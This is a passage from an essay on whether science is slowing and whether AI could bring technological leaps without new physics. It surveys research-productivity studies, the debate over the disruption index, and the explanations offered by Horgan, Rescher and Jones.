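Frisch was speaking with hindsight, and cleverness alone would not have been enough to build a bomb. A chain reaction requires each fission to release enough neutrons to cause at least one more, and physicists in 1939 had to measure how many it released. A superintelligence in 1934 could perhaps have told Fermi that he had split uranium, but it would still have needed his laboratory. In 1800, before anyone knew that atoms had nuclei, it would have had very little evidence to work from.

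### Leaps under laws that people already knew

Nuclear weapons kept improving after 1945 without new fundamental physics. By 1960 the best ones were five million times as strong as TNT, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015). That is about 1,100 times as strong as the first bombs. Much of the gain came from adding fusion, which physicists had understood since the 1930s.

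The integrated circuit was an advance in manufacturing that relied on the same physics as a single transistor. In 1958 and 1959, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce worked out how to make several transistors and their connections in one piece of semiconductor. The largest chips now hold more than a hundred billion transistors.

The best-known gene-editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, comes from a system that bacteria evolved to defend themselves against viruses. It combines a protein that cuts DNA with a short strand of RNA that guides the protein to a matching sequence. In 2012 researchers showed that they could choose which sequence it cuts. This depended on discoveries about bacteria but required no new laws of physics, since the mechanism had already evolved under the same laws.

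Neural networks depended even less on new discoveries about nature. These programs learn by adjusting the strengths of millions or billions of connections, and researchers had been experimenting with simple ones since the 1950s. In 2012, a network called AlexNet won an image-labelling contest, which persuaded many researchers to take the method seriously. It combined known techniques with a large set of labelled pictures and two graphics cards made for video games.

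| Technology | Newest law or basic phenomenon it needed | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, 1945 | Fission, 1938 | 7 |
| Transistor, 1947 | Quantum mechanics, 1926 | 21 |
| Integrated circuit, 1958 | Quantum mechanics, 1926 | 32 |
| Transatlantic radio, 1901 | Maxwell's equations, 1865 | 36 |
| Pearl Street power station, 1882 | Faraday's law, 1831 | 51 |
| CRISPR gene editing, 2012 | Quantum mechanics, through chemistry, 1926 | 86 |
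| AlexNet, 2012 | Quantum mechanics, through its chips, 1926 | 86 |

These are famous cases, and someone else could choose different ones. Grace's 2020 survey is a little more systematic, covering 38 trends and finding ten events that each advanced some measure of technology by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. She lists a new physical phenomenon as a possible factor in only one of them, nuclear weapons. The other nine include an Egyptian pyramid, the George Washington Bridge and a very large steamship.

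The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how a sudden leap can come from gradual progress. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't improve the record time across the ocean until they could fly the 1,600 or so miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners.

Grace's group picked many of its trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the survey can't show how common jumps are. A jump also isn't the same as an important invention, since the steamship ran at a loss for years and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its trend. Still, the survey is decent evidence that technology can leap without new physics.

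No technology in ordinary use appears to depend on a fundamental law that physicists discovered after completing the Standard Model in the 1970s. The most likely candidates rely on older discoveries. Hospital PET scanners use positrons, discovered in 1932, and archaeologists look inside pyramids with muons, discovered in 1936. The World Wide Web was invented at CERN to help physicists share documents, and it required no new physics.

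For the reasons Carroll gives, engineers are unlikely to find a use for the newer particles. The lack of uses so far may still be only a delay, since electric power took fifty-one years to follow Faraday's law. But if large technological leaps required new laws, the past half-century should have had almost none, yet it produced the personal computer, the mobile phone, gene editing and chatbots.

A sceptic might answer that these advances are small beside earlier ones. In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, Vinding draws on the economist Robert Gordon, who argues that many of the great innovations of 1870 to 1970 could happen only once. Communication at the speed of light is one example. Reaching that speed ended progress on the delay before a message starts to arrive, but not on how much data can be sent per second. By Grace's account, the first transatlantic telegraph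 cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, in 1988, carried 280 million bits per second. A single modern cable can carry over 200 trillion, about 700,000 times as much, and its engineers needed no new fundamental law.

### Why knowing the laws is not enough

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson explained why so much can remain to be discovered after the fundamental laws are known. He accepted that everything obeys the same laws, and that physicists already knew them except under extreme conditions, but he denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and "reconstruct the universe". Large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody would guess from studying a few, and he considered research into that behavior as fundamental as any other.

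One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the base, turning the pyramid inside out, and it does this about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule that weighs twice as much flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. The same equations apply to all three molecules, but a chemist who works with sugar needs the idea of a fixed handedness, which would be wrong for ammonia.

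Superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some cold materials, took much longer to explain. Anderson notes that physicists had every law they needed 30 years before anyone explained it. The 1957 explanation helped Brian Josephson predict a new effect in superconductors. Anderson expected this effect to matter for future computers, and today some companies build quantum computers around it.

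Grace's survey reports that physicists also understood the same explanation to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at around that temperature. The following year a related ceramic superconducted at over 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin. None of this broke a fundamental law. The supposed limit came from a theory of how particular materials behave, and people had treated it as though it applied to all materials.

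Anderson's argument undermines the idea that invention ends when fundamental physics does, but it also means that an AI couldn't derive new inventions directly from the equations. In *Future Summary*, Wilczek similarly concedes that physicists can deduce numerical consequences directly from the fundamental laws only "in special, simple cases". How far an AI could get around that difficulty depends partly on computing.

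There is plenty to search through. A protein is a chain of units called amino acids, and living things mostly use 20 kinds. With 20 choices for each unit, a fairly short protein of 100 units has 20¹⁰⁰ possible chains, or about 10¹³⁰. A trillion tests per second for each of the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, running since the Big Bang with no repeats, would have covered less than one part in 10²⁰ of the possibilities.

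A large number of possible designs doesn't prove that good ones remain. Most of these chains would probably be useless, and many of the rest would do the same job as an existing protein. But even if only one chain in 10⁵⁰ did anything valuable, there would still be 10⁸⁰ valuable chains. Nobody can say from the laws of physics alone how much better the best of them would be than the proteins we already have.

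### What a complete physics would rule out

The sceptical argument depends on using "law" in two senses, because neither sense makes both premises true. Physicists may well know all the fundamental equations that matter for technology, but most of the leaps above didn't need a new one. Leaps often do need a new law in the looser sense of any useful regularity, as Yudkowsky's air conditioner did. Noddack's critics likewise lacked the liquid-drop picture of the nucleus. But nobody claims that scientists have found all such regularities.

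Sceptics are right that a large technological leap can depend on new laws of physics. In 1900, physicists knew no law that explained nuclear energy, and an inventor who reasoned only from the laws of the time would have missed the largest jump in the history of explosives. If physics is now complete at the energies people can reach, neither human engineers nor an AI will find a comparable store of energy by discovering a new law. Even if it isn't, a second million-fold jump in energy per kilogram looks impossible. Fission already releases about a thousandth of the energy in the fuel's mass, so converting all of that mass would yield only about 1,100 times as much.

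That removes some of the more alarming surprises we might imagine from a superintelligence, and it also saves the AI a great deal of work. An inventor who wanted radio in 1800 first needed Faraday, Maxwell and most of a century of experiments. An AI that wants a better enzyme today still has to find it, but the equations governing the enzyme's atoms are already in textbooks.

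## Is scientific progress slowing down?

The last premise of the sceptical argument is that science is slowing because little is left to discover. Researchers can measure a slowdown without knowing its cause, but whether they find one depends on what they count. A field can produce more in total while each researcher produces less, or publish more papers than ever while its average discovery becomes less important.

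Total scientific output is still growing by most counts, but there is good evidence that the same rate of technological progress now takes far more research than it did fifty years ago. Researchers disagree about whether the average discovery has become less important, and *Nature* published an exchange between two opposing groups in August 2026.

### How much research does progress take?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity, which is a field's rate of progress divided by its research effort. The rate of progress is a percentage, such as the yearly growth in crop yields. Effort is measured as an "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so money for laboratories and equipment counts too.

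The best example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. That is growth of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold.

Suppose 1,000 researchers were working to increase the number of transistors on a chip in 1971. Doubling the number took two years, so it required 2,000 researcher-years. In 2014 a doubling still took two years, but 18 times as many researchers were working on it, so it required 36,000 researcher-years. Research productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of about 7% a year, or a halving roughly every ten years.

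Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay that disputes what these results mean, gives the figures for crops and the whole US economy:

| What was improving | Period | Rate of progress | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | Steady, 35% a year | 18-fold |
| Yields of major US crops | 1969–2009 | Steady, 1.5% a year | 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop |
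| Productivity of the US economy | Since the 1930s | Slower than before | 20-fold |

Medical research has also become less productive. The number of new drugs approved in the United States, relative to research effort, fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015. Across the whole economy, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to the summary in *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), so a country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

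These results depend on measuring progress in percentages, so a fall in research productivity doesn't mean that researchers achieve less in absolute terms. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. Even with 18 times as many researchers per doubling, each researcher-year added more than 160,000 times as many transistors. Percentages are still the more sensible measure, because a thousand extra transistors made a huge difference to a chip in 1971 and almost none in 2014.

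It also doesn't mean progress has slowed. Chips and crops improved as fast at the end of these periods as at the beginning, although improving them took more research effort. *Draft for comment*, an essay on a forum about progress, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone doesn't imply stagnation. Progress can continue at the same rate as long as research effort grows fast enough.

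The 18-fold figure may somewhat overstate the loss of productivity. Chip companies also do research on cheaper manufacturing and lower energy use, which a count of transistors doesn't measure. If the share of research devoted to such goals has grown, the number of researchers working purely on density rose by less than a factor of 18. That share would have to be very large to account for the whole increase.

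### Are there fewer ideas, or does each bring less growth?

Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth rather than observing them directly, so anything that keeps a good idea from raising output looks like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy, perhaps because they haven't heard of them or don't want the risk. Crop yields would stagnate even though the researchers were doing very well.

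Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to separate the two by using patents as a measure of ideas. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms with faster growth in patents also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But the growth not explained by patents declined.

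According to Asterisk, the 2025 version of the paper found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977. The ratio varies so much that the rise could be due to chance, but a large fall looks unlikely. Firms were also producing three times as many "breakthrough" patents per research dollar. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The top 5% of patents by this measure include those for the telephone, the typewriter and frozen food.

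The weakness of this reply is that patents differ in how much invention they represent. A firm can divide one invention among several patents, or patent minor changes to keep competitors away. American patenting surged after Congress created a specialised patent court in 1982, and economists have argued over how much of the surge reflected more invention. The breakthrough measure is meant to correct for this, but it is based on the patents' wording rather than on what the inventions achieved.

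Fort and colleagues also looked at how much a company's share price moves when it receives a patent. By that measure, the average patent has become less valuable. Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding good technology. But the result would be the same if the average patent contained a smaller idea, as Bloom and colleagues' account would suggest.

The reply is more convincing for the whole economy than for chips. National growth depends partly on whether the best firms win customers from weaker ones, so it can slow even if inventors are as productive as ever. The number of transistors on a chip depends much less on this. The patent data from Fort and colleagues therefore don't explain why doubling that number takes 18 times as many researchers as it used to.

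Both groups accept that research effort has risen a great deal without a matching rise in economic growth. They disagree about whether researchers now produce fewer useful ideas for the same effort. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, points out that the disagreement matters for plans to use AI to do the work of many researchers. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs more researchers, but if Fort and colleagues are right, it may already have enough ideas and be short of something else.

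### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Growth figures and patent counts are weak evidence about basic science. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) used citations instead in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*. The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2023 and became one of the most discussed papers of that year.

Research is disruptive, in the sense used here, if it makes earlier work obsolete instead of building on it. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 double-helix model of DNA replaced earlier models, including a triple helix by Linus Pauling, so researchers who cited their paper had little reason to cite Pauling's as well. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham used established theorems to develop a method for calculating how electrons are distributed, and researchers who cited it often cited the older theorems too. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, but only Watson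 and Crick's was disruptive.

The CD index (for consolidation and disruption) turns this into a number. To calculate it for a paper P, researchers usually take all the papers from the next five years that cite P or any of the sources in its reference list. They count the papers that cite P but none of its sources (F), those that cite both (B), and those that cite only the sources (R). Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

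If six later papers cite only P, two cite both P and one of its sources, and two cite only the sources, the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 2), or 0.4. Scores range from −1, which means that every later paper citing P also cites its sources, to 1, which means that none of them do. Watson and Crick's paper scores 0.62, and Kohn and Sham's scores −0.22.

Park and colleagues calculated the index for about 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010 and for about 3.5 million US patents. The average for papers fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. The average for patents on drugs and medicine fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. Most of the decline came early, and it slowed after about 1980 in the physical and life sciences.

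These are averages. The number of highly disruptive papers each year hardly changed, but their share fell because the total number of papers grew so much. If the total had grown only because journals accepted more minor work, the average would have fallen without any loss of important discoveries. Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at leading journals and Nobel-winning work, and found a decline there too.

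The average also gives every paper the same weight. *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023) objects that a paper with a score of −1 and only two citations would cancel out a paper with a score of 1 and a thousand citations. A few papers may account for most of a field's progress, so this average is a poor guide to how fast the field is moving.

### The missing reference lists

A more serious charge is that the decline comes from errors in the databases. If a database has no reference list for a paper, nobody can appear to have cited its sources. Both B and R are then zero, so a single citation is enough to give the paper a perfect score of 1. The example above shows how much difference this makes, and also how the score changes if one of P's sources is famous:

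| Situation | F (cite only P) | B (cite both) | R (cite only sources) | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| The database lacks P's reference list | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Thirty more papers cite one of P's sources | 6 | 2 | 32 | 0.1 |

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents in Park and colleagues' data had a disruptiveness score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software left them out of the histograms, but they were still counted in the averages. When they are excluded, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappears for papers and shrinks considerably for patents.

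Holst and colleagues then looked up the original documents for a hundred papers and a hundred patents that had perfect scores and no recorded references. They found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did contain references. Records with missing references are more common for older work, so they raise the early averages and create the appearance of a decline. The researchers also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper made and received. The shuffled data showed nearly the same decline as the real data.

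In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the critics had used a bad database. The critics' sample of a hundred papers came from SciSciNet, a free alternative to their own source, the commercial Web of Science. SciSciNet had about three times as many works without references as the Web of Science. Many were editorials, obituaries and books, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the hundred papers, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had recorded references correctly for 45 of them.

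This is a good answer to the claim that nearly all such records are errors. But Holst and colleagues found that removing the perfect scores also flattened the trend in the Web of Science data. Even when a record is correct, the formula gives an old paper with no reference list the maximum disruption score, whatever the paper contains. Park and colleagues defend including these papers because some opened up new fields, as Dennis Gabor's paper on holography did. Others may lack references only because authors gave fewer at the time.

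The second part of the reply is more persuasive. Park and colleagues applied the critics' own statistical model, which adjusts separately for works without references, to the original data. Papers' scores still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They point out that this drop is about as large as the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131.

A drop of 0.082 is only about a fifth of the drop in the original averages. The comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for other changes, such as the number of references. But it suggests that most of the fall in the 2023 paper came from works without references, though a real decline in the index could remain.

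The comparison with Nobel winners also makes the remaining decline sound larger than it is. Most papers have scores close to zero, so a small change can move a paper past many others. By Park and colleagues' figures, adding 0.082 to the score of a paper in the middle of the ranking would lift it to the 93rd percentile. It is also unclear whether Nobel-winning papers are a good standard. In *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026) report mixed evidence on whether Nobel-winning papers are more disruptive than ordinary ones. They plan to ask immunologists which discoveries were revolutionary and then check whether the papers reporting them have high scores.

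*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, almost three years after the critics first submitted their work. By then, the critique's title had become more cautious. According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where several of the critics work, the title now states that data artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, said that the correction doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, presented the exchange as a refutation of the critics.

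The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that Holst's and Funk's groups still disagree about the Web of Science data. Holst says his team reconstructed the original analysis, while Funk says they did it improperly. The magazine calls the question of a slowdown "moot", meaning open.

### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, the index would have another problem. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) argues that scores fall automatically as scientists publish more papers with longer reference lists. The average article cited 9 sources in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. The number of citations scientists make each year doubles about every 13.6 years.

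A longer reference list is more likely to include a famous source that thousands of other papers also cite. Those papers all count towards R, and a larger R pushes the index towards zero. In the last row of the table, thirty additional papers cite one of P's sources, and P's score falls from 0.4 to 0.1 even though P and its citation count haven't changed.

Between 2011 and 2015, the journal *PNAS* published some papers in a longer online format, which had longer reference lists but were otherwise much like its ordinary papers. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, used the two formats as a natural test of their explanation and found support for it. They also analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the length of the reference list. The remaining trend was tiny, and disruptiveness rose slightly after 2005.

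Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, object that this analysis starts too late, because the steepest decline came before 1990, and that it leaves out papers with fewer than ten references or more than a thousand citations, which might include some of the most disruptive work. The first point is fair, but if most of the fall happened before 1990, the original finding is weak evidence that science is slowing now.

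Park and colleagues have tried several corrections for citation inflation. One drops R from the formula, leaving (F − B)/(F + B). In the example, this version equals 0.5 no matter how many papers cite only P's sources. It still declines over time in the real data but stays flat in randomly shuffled data.

That removes the most direct effect of citation inflation, but perhaps not all of it. Papers with longer reference lists have more room to cite both P and its sources, which raises B. The flat line in the shuffled data may not be informative either, because with random citations a later paper would rarely cite both P and one of its sources. Petersen and colleagues maintain that citation inflation can explain even the milder decline in this version of the index.

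### Evidence without citations

Other evidence for a decline doesn't depend on citations. In their first study, Park and colleagues divided the number of different words in paper titles by the total number of words. This ratio fell by 76.5% to 88% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance". The changes are suggestive, but the ratio tends to fall whenever there is more text, because writers reuse common words.

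Wu and colleagues, including the original study's three authors, collected 105 studies of disruptiveness, most of which found a decline. One study of the wording of US patents found that disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declining disruptiveness in mobile phones, cars, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints.

The case for a slowdown is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because many of them use the same citation databases and variants of the same index and so could share the same errors. In comparisons between products, the earliest items may look more original than later ones because the data include few or none of their predecessors. One study of 4,114 car models found that earlier models were more disruptive, but its data began in 2014, and the car industry was probably not at its most inventive that year.

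Findings about patents depend heavily on the choice of measure. The study of patent wording in Wu and colleagues' collection found a steep decline, but Fort and colleagues, who also used a measure based on wording, found more breakthroughs per research dollar. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive patents stayed about the same each year. These can't all be good measures of the same thing.

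Wu and colleagues list exceptions to the decline, citing studies in which disruptiveness rose in fetal surgery, in AI research after 2014, and among information-technology patents after 2008. Such rises would be hard to explain if the index simply fell everywhere as reference lists grew. They suggest that the index picks up something besides changes in record-keeping, though they don't show that the overall decline is real.

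### Nobel Prizes in physics

Another way to judge the importance of discoveries is to ask scientists. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen did this for their 2018 Atlantic article, *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*. They showed physicists at leading universities pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and asked which had contributed more to scientific understanding. They used the answers to calculate how often physicists would choose a discovery from each decade over discoveries from other decades.

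In Collison and Nielsen's survey on physics, discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s were rated highest, and later ones were generally rated lower. That early period produced quantum mechanics, the discovery of the neutron, and X-ray crystallography, which uses X-rays to work out how atoms are arranged in a crystal. Collison and Nielsen left out discoveries from the 1990s onward because the Nobel committee had recognized too few of them. In their similar surveys on chemistry and medicine, more recent discoveries did slightly better than older ones.

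The survey measures the importance of each winning discovery, not how many discoveries physicists make in total. Older discoveries also have an advantage, since they have had more time to prove useful and every physics student learns about them. But older discoveries in chemistry and medicine should have had the same advantage, and those fields showed no decline. This is therefore some evidence that winning discoveries in physics have become less important, but it doesn't support the same claim about science in general.

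The delay between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has also grown. According to Santo Fortunato and colleagues in *Growing Time Lag Threatens Nobels* (2014), only about 11% of physics prizes before 1940 came more than twenty years after the discovery, compared with about 60% since 1985. Wilhelm Röntgen received his prize six years after discovering X-rays, and Peter Higgs received his 49 years after proposing the particle that bears his name. Park and colleagues mention the growing delay as a sign that recent work falls short of past work.

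A growing delay could just as well mean that there are more good discoveries than prizes. Suppose physicists make two worthy discoveries a year and the committee rewards one, always taking the oldest first. After forty years it will have rewarded forty of the eighty discoveries and reached only those from year twenty. The delay will have grown to twenty years, though physicists were as productive as ever. It would also grow if recent discoveries were so poor that the committee had to go back to older ones, so we can't tell from the delay alone which explanation is right.

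Some delays in awarding the Nobel Prize in Physics have more to do with experiments. The committee waited until the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 and awarded the prize the next year. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, and three of them received the prize in 2017.

### Has AI changed any of these trends?

It is too early to tell from the long-running measurements. The chip data end in 2014, and the papers Park and colleagues studied end in 2010. The usual version of the CD index needs five years of later citations, so nobody can calculate a complete score for a 2026 paper until 2031.

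The rise in disruptiveness after 2014 was in papers about AI, so it doesn't show that AI made other research more productive. The evidence is mixed even for AI itself, because another study in Wu and colleagues' collection found that AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020.

The clearest recent change is in the number of papers. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) describes a surge over three years in papers that analyse openly available health data, many with misleading or biologically implausible findings. Spick and colleagues examined 36 major datasets and used the trend before 2023 to predict how many papers should have followed, according to the GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026). They suspect that paper mills, which produce and sell manuscripts, are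 using AI to write them.

Judged by the number of papers, this would look like a boom in health research. Output per researcher would also appear to rise, at least for researchers who put their names on such papers. But the papers' reference lists also add to citation inflation, so the CD index could fall further in the coming years even if AI were helping scientists make more real discoveries.

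## If science is slowing, is it because little is left to discover?

*Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a fall in research productivity isn't enough to identify its cause. It compares research to a car that slows down while burning more fuel, which could be climbing a hill, crossing rough ground or wearing out its engine. Its author had earlier tried to show that ideas are not what is getting harder to find, but admits to having proved only that something is getting harder and "we aren't sure what".

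If science is slowing, how much AI could help depends on the cause. Ten million AI scientists would find little if little is left to discover, but they might change a lot if the problem is that people need decades of training or that universities reward the wrong work.

### John Horgan and the end of science

John Horgan argued in his 1996 book *The End of Science* that science has few major discoveries left to make, and he answers "Hell no" to the title question of *Was I Wrong about "The End of Science"?* He thinks modern theories are largely true, so later discoveries will add detail to them without overturning them. He also thinks the biggest remaining questions, such as where the universe came from and how a brain produces a mind, may be unsolvable. He therefore expects no more insights as large as evolution, quantum mechanics or the Big Bang.

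Scientists mostly hated the book. At a panel in New York in November 1996, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould called the thesis "ridiculous", and Edward Witten, the leading string theorist, promised that the next 35 years would be among the greatest in theoretical physics. Thirty of those years have passed, and in the search for deeper laws Horgan's forecast has held up better than Witten's. As Horgan (2025) recalls in *The End of Physics?*, he bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 in 2002 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory by 2020, and he won the bet.

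Why Evolution Is True's *John Horgan makes a strawman argument against "consilience"* (2021) lists discoveries made since Horgan's book, including the Higgs boson and dark energy. The Higgs is a poor counterexample because it confirmed a prediction from the 1960s. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is a better one, and Horgan concedes that the acceleration comes closest to contradicting him. Whether it contradicts him depends on what counts as fundamental. In a discussion of *Book review* (2018) on her blog Backreaction, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder notes that Horgan admits he is unclear about this. That makes his thesis hard to test, since he can always call a new discovery an extension of an old one.

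Horgan's two reasons have different implications for AI. If our theories are already right, an AI will mostly confirm them. But if the remaining questions are too hard for humans, a much more intelligent AI might be able to answer them. Even such an AI could not detect the strings in string theory, because they are about 10⁻³⁵ metres long, far too small for any conceivable experiment.

Horgan also expects our descendants to learn much more about nature and to invent gadgets "even cooler than smart phones". So the writer best known for saying that science is ending doesn't think technology is ending too. He has even become more hopeful about physics, because he thinks quantum computers might restore the back-and-forth between theory and experiment that drove the field a century ago.

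### Instruments that cost more each time

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher offered a different explanation in *Scientific progress* (1978). He thought discovery has no natural end but costs more at every step. *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (Rescher, 1996) describes science as exploring conditions instead of places. People began with the temperatures, pressures and energies around them, which they could study with their senses. To find anything new, they had to move to more extreme conditions, which takes equipment.

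Each generation of equipment makes a certain set of discoveries possible. Once scientists have made the main ones, they need new equipment, typically about ten times as capable, to make more. Rescher borrows the astronomer Arthur Eddington's example of a fisherman whose net has a two-inch mesh. The fisherman will never catch smaller fish, and hiring more fishermen with the same kind of net wouldn't help.

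Particle accelerators fit this well. Ernest Lawrence's first cyclotron, in 1931, reached about 80,000 electronvolts and reportedly cost $25, or roughly $500 in today's money. The LHC reaches 1.36 × 10¹³ electronvolts and cost around $5 billion, even though it reused an old tunnel. The energy rose about 170 million-fold and the price about ten million-fold, so on average each tenfold increase in energy multiplied the price by seven. Physicists now get more energy per dollar than Lawrence did, but this doesn't help them because nobody needs to repeat his experiments. To keep raising the energy tenfold at regular intervals, they have to increase spending exponentially.

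Rescher's account assumes, without proof, that important phenomena are spread evenly through the unexplored conditions. The LHC reached about seven times the energy of the previous record holder and found nothing beyond the Standard Model. At higher energies, at least, Horgan may be closer to the truth. Other directions have been more productive. Since 2015, detectors sensitive enough to register gravitational waves have observed many collisions between black holes.

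On Rescher's view, a sudden supply of AI researchers would quickly work through whatever existing instruments can reveal, then wait for better ones. In *Priceless Knowledge?*, Rescher puts the limit at what we can afford, and AI could raise that limit by making society richer or instruments cheaper. But rising costs at the frontier of physics needn't slow technology, because, as Carroll argues, whatever physicists find under the extreme conditions studied there will be nearly useless to engineers.

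### Harder ideas without an end

Many economists assume that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work, but that ideas don't run out. This is called the fishing-out effect. It doesn't depend on colliders or other expensive instruments, so it could apply equally to a chemist with a notebook.

Computer chips give some idea of how strong the effect is. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If companies had kept the number of researchers constant, each doubling would have taken longer than the last, but progress would not have stopped.

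Suppose AI then multiplied the number of chip researchers by a thousand. If the 14% pattern held and the new researchers were as useful as the old, a year's work would produce about thirty doublings, or a billion times as many transistors per chip. The actual gain would be smaller, because the researchers would duplicate one another's work, wait for factories, and run into the size of atoms long before the thirtieth doubling. But the calculation shows that ideas getting harder at this rate would be a minor obstacle to an AI workforce of that size, and that something else would stop it first.

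Research productivity has also fallen in medicine and the wider economy, where nobody knows how many doublings physics allows. The evidence for fishing-out is mostly that effort has risen much faster than results, which Horgan and Rescher would also expect. The explanations differ on what happens if effort keeps growing. Under fishing-out, progress continues as long as effort grows.

### The burden of knowledge

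In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that innovation gets harder as knowledge accumulates, because scientists and inventors are born knowing nothing and have more to learn before they can add to a field. They can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less of their lives for inventing, or by learning a narrower subject, which forces them to work in teams.

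The microprocessor is one of his examples. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to an account Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

Jones looked for the same pattern in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. To find inventors' ages, he had a program look up 224,152 inventors on a website that lists birthdays. About a quarter of them had a unique match.

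| Measure | Change over time |
|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 to 2.33 |
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade |
| Specialisation (how rarely a lone inventor switches field) | Up about 6% per decade |

Team size rose in all 36 technological categories. Patents that built on a longer chain of earlier patents also had larger teams, as the theory predicts. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

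Inventors in nearly every category got their first patent at about 29, whether they worked on nuclear technology or furniture. Jones attributes this to career choice. Few people would enter a field that demanded ten more years of study for the same income, so people who choose a difficult field learn a smaller part of it instead.

These trends are real but small. Larger teams alone would cut the number of patents per inventor by about a quarter over the 24 years. If research productivity across the US economy halved every 13 years, it fell by nearly three-quarters in the same period. Starting a career a year or two later hardly changes the comparison. Narrow training could also make people's ideas worse in ways that patent counts miss, so the burden of knowledge may explain more of the decline than this. But teams may have grown partly because telephones and email made it easier to work together.

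Of all the explanations, the burden of knowledge gives AI the largest advantage. Jones's argument rests on the fact that people can't hand over knowledge as they would a machine, because every newcomer has to learn it again at a limited rate. An AI needs to learn a field only once, and its developers can then run as many copies as their computers allow. One system could know what Hoff, Mazor and Faggin knew between them. Jones points out that the burden of knowledge affects economic growth much as fishing-out does, and could be the cause of fishing-out. If so, some of the apparent shortage of ideas left to find is due to how slowly people learn.

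### Methods, money and careers

Hossenfelder agrees with Horgan that the foundations of physics have stalled, but she blames physicists. In Nautilus' *The Present Phase of Stagnation in the Foundations of Physics*, she points out that none of the tens of thousands of predictions theorists made for the LHC has come true. She thinks theorists try to solve problems that don't exist, such as a theory's lack of beauty, and reward each other for working on popular topics.

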